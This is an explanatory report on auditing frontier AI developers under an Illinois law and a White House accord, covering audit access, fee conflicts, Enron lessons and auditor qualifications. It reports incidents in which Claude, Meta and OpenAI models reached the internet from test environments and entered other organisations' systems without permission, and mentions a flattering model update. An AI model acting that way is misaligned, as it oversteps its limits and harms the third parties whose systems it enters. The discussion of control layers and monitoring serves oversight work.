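The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

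The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes the GPT-4o update that flattered users, regardless of how many people took bad advice from it, and a model that reveals someone's home address.

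The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents that the developer publishes with redactions. The developer may forbid notes and copies, and may require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The law does not mention interviews or a right to run tests on a model. An auditor could argue that nobody can assess a safeguard without testing it, so the model counts as necessary material. A developer could reply that a compliance audit needs only the records of the developer's own tests.

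The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the appointment and powers of the senior staff responsible for them. This may be the most informative part, because it is similar to asking, as bank supervisors do, whether a model's critics have enough influence to get it changed.

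Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Readers will still learn much more than from an ISO certificate. METR confirmed that the redactions in Anthropic's report were reasonable, but the law does not require anyone to do this.

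A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a developer at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. By the estimates in the assurance-level proposal, a thorough audit could cost at least as much as the maximum fine for a first violation, so the law relies partly on developers wanting to avoid bad publicity.

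### A kept promise can be a weak one

Suppose two developers test whether beginners can complete a difficult laboratory task with their model's help. Developer A's framework requires extra safeguards if more than 20% succeed, and Developer B's if more than 50% do. In both tests, 35% succeed. Developer A has to add safeguards before release, while Developer B can release its model as it is. If each developer follows its own framework, both auditors will report substantial compliance.

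If Developer A instead releases its model without the extra safeguards, its auditor must report a deviation and the attorney general can seek a fine. Developer B faces neither consequence, even though it has sold an equally capable model with equally few safeguards. A company that sets itself a demanding target risks a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001, and in Illinois it also risks a fine.

An auditor has little basis for challenging the 50% figure. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and accepted best practices, but no accepted standard sets a number for such a test. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", American accountants' term for their rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters such as planning and evidence and contain no test for a language model.

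Developers can also revise their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. Developer A could raise its threshold to 50% on 28 February, release the model on 1 March and publish the change and its reason at the end of the month. An auditor should therefore compare the date of every change with the dates of test results and releases. If a developer raised a threshold the week after a model exceeded it, the auditor should discuss this in the report, even if the developer met every deadline.

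The audit duty is still worth having because, without it, a developer can publish a strict policy and ignore it without outsiders being able to tell. An audit gives customers and legislators reason to trust that a developer follows its published threshold, so they can meaningfully compare a threshold of 20% with one of 50%. Once several frameworks and audit reports are public, the state agency could use its yearly report to recommend a fixed minimum.

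### The text of the accord

The accord is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Trump signed it, as did the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Google (Sundar Pichai) and the chip company Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

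The companies commit themselves to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
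- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the people who run the controls, receives their reports and the auditors', and ensures that the company deals with any problems.

The clause about hacking follows recent incidents in model testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

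The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates, which Stan lists, citing a White House statement.

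| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene the independent board committee for a review of compliance |

These deadlines are in an odd order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has written the minimum standards for its controls, and the auditor needs those standards as criteria. The company could ask the auditor to comment on the drafts, which would probably improve them, but the auditor would then have helped to write the criteria for its own audit. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

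### The accord and the three lines of a company

Large companies often organise their controls according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' "three lines" model. The first line is the staff who do the work and manage its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board. The table applies the model to the type of incident that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reported.

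| Role | Layer of the accord | Example: keeping a model under test off the internet |
|---|---|---|
| First line | First | Engineers block the connection |
| Second line | Second, perhaps | Security specialists try to get through the block every week |
| Third line | Second, perhaps | Internal auditors check that the specialists made every attempt and that somebody followed up the failures |
| External auditor | Third | An outside firm repeats a sample of the attempts |
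| Board | Fourth | A committee asks why a faulty block stayed in use for two weeks |

The accord's second layer could belong to either the second or the third line. Checking whether controls work is an auditor's job, but making sure that the company fixes them is usually a manager's. A team that does both will eventually audit its own repairs. The December commitment makes the layer's place even less clear, because it describes a team that monitors model safety. A company could meet that commitment with a group that monitors the models, without appointing anyone to check whether the monitoring works.

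The EU's code of practice avoids this ambiguity by making assurance a separate responsibility. A signatory that follows the code could assign the accord's second layer to the people responsible for assurance.

Internal auditors need protection from the managers they examine. According to Governance Authority's glossary entry *Internal Audit Independence*, this usually means reporting to the board or its audit committee. The entry distinguishes independence, which depends on the auditors' place in the organisation, from objectivity, which is an individual's unbiased state of mind. A fair-minded auditor whose budget depends on the head of product is objective but not independent.

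An internal team has one large advantage over an outside firm because it is there all year. It can follow a training run from the first day and learn about a new model before the company announces it. The external auditor can then build on the internal team's work instead of repeating all of it. For example, if the internal team made 400 attempts to get past the internet block, the outside firm could repeat 60 of them, chosen at random. If it gets the same result every time, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the internal results are wrong.

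The block suits this arrangement because a connection either works or does not, and each layer can check it afresh. Monitoring a model's alignment is harder. If the engineers, the internal team and the outside firm all use the same test questions, they will all miss the same fault and tell the board committee that they found no problem. A committee that wants the layers to be independent should ask whether the external auditor used its own tests.

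### Enron and the auditor's fee

The companies choose and pay their auditors under both the Illinois law and the accord. Listed companies also pay for the audits of their accounts. The best-known failure of that arrangement is Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. An Andersen partner who challenged the accounts would have put both fees at risk.

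The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, cites the case as evidence of what auditors have at stake, since a single fraud can destroy a firm. Andersen collapsed the following year, but the prospect of losing one of the most valuable reputations in its profession did not stop the partners who approved Enron's accounts. A firm's reputation also suffers only if outsiders discover the failure. It took a bankruptcy to expose Andersen's, and an auditor's failure to notice a weakness in a language model's safeguards might never be discovered.

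Congress then changed several rules for auditors of listed companies through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, rather than relying on reputation. Neither Illinois nor the accord has fully copied these changes.

| | Listed companies' accounts since 2002 | Illinois | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | Independent directors on the audit committee | The developer | The developer |
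| Payment | By the company, under the committee's control | By the developer, but never dependent on the result | No rule |
| Advising the same client | Mostly forbidden | Not mentioned; the report must disclose conflicts of interest | No rule |
| Change of lead auditor | At least every five years | No rule | No rule |
| Who inspects auditors | A public oversight board | Nobody | Nobody |

Illinois also forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but the law does not define "financial interest". Shares would surely count. It is less clear whether the ban covers an evaluator that gets free use of a developer's models, or a consulting firm that earns money by installing them for customers. A firm could also design a developer's safety controls and later audit them, provided that it disclosed the conflict. ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter here, since it bars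 certification bodies from advising their certification clients on AI management.

The ban on payment by result prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. A longer contract would help, since an auditor with a five-year appointment can keep the job after an unwelcome report.

Illinois will charge every large developer a share of the cost of running the law, and a stronger remedy could build on that charge. Legislators could add the auditors' fees to it and let the state agency assign an auditor to each company, so that developers would still pay for the audits but could not choose who performs them. However, the agency would need enough expertise to select good auditors, and few people have it.

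### Deciding who is qualified

In an article about the accord, Desai objects that it does not specify who is qualified to make an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and an independent review of the auditors' work. She also warns against making the process too expensive for small developers.

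Desai's firm, Schellman, sells assessments of this kind, as her article discloses, and Anthropic, one of the signatories, is a client. Requiring formal qualifications would benefit a company that already holds accreditations and keep out some newer competitors. But the text of the accord confirms her central point, since "independent" is the only qualification it sets for the auditor.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of another audit firm, A-LIGN, makes a similar request. It presents rules for auditors as protection for firms that do the work properly and could otherwise be undercut by those that do not. The argument is plausible. If one firm offers a four-month investigation for $1 million and another offers three weeks of document review for $300,000, the developer can announce an independent audit after hiring either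 one. The cheaper firm will usually win the contract unless customers can tell the difference.

Deciding who is qualified is difficult because the work needs two kinds of skill. According to Desai, technical evaluators understand models and attacks, assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither background is enough to audit every part of an AI system. Illinois requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore lead an audit and hire specialists to test the model, or a group of specialists could lead it and hire accountants.

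California and Virginia deal with auditors directly. According to the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bills at hearings, California enacted two complementary laws in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the law's term for outside auditors of AI. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

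As the Transparency Coalition describes them, neither California law requires a developer to have an audit. California does have a register of auditors, which Illinois lacks even though it requires audits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state's register may still end up determining who performs the audits that Illinois requires. The register's value will depend on the conditions for joining it. If applicants only have to fill in a form, the register will name auditors without showing much about their competence.

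Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license independent auditors and to recommend a law. If the study goes to plan, legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Britain has taken a slower route. In a roadmap of September 2025, the UK government proposed to build up the profession before regulating it. It planned a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need and clarify what information they should receive. It also announced an £11 million fund for better methods of assurance. Under this approach, a later licence would test for skills that had already been identified. But the roadmap does not require developers to give auditors access, so British auditors may be well qualified and still unable to do the work.

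None of these schemes yet has an equivalent of the oversight board that Congress created after Enron. That board's inspectors review a sample of completed audits and judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. An equivalent for AI would need access to the auditors' working papers. Illinois law exempts such papers from public disclosure, which suggests that the state may receive them, but it does not require anyone to review them.

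### Federal law and the wait for a first audit

Nobody has yet had to complete an audit under these rules. The accord's signatories have until the end of 2026 to hire auditors. In Illinois, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028, but the law sets no deadline for the report, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

Federal law could change before then. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order against a costly patchwork of state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one (pre-emption). The administration's national framework would pre-empt state AI laws, according to an automated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework was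 still a proposal in July.

The federal approach remains voluntary for the companies. Crowell & Moring mention an executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how much computing power brings a model into the scheme. According to the White House accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Codifying them would give the accord's text a role in any federal audit duty.

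If Congress overrode state AI laws without creating a federal audit duty, the Illinois audits might never begin. If Congress did create one, Illinois could use an existing procedure to designate the federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, and a developer could then choose to comply with that instead. A developer that made this choice and broke the federal rule would also violate the Illinois law, so the state's attorney general could still seek a fine.

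The accord could not serve as that equivalent in its present form. Illinois would accept only a federal text whose rules on reporting serious incidents and on independent audits are about as strict as its own. None of the accord's four layers requires companies to report incidents to the government, and a company can satisfy the third layer with any auditor it considers independent.
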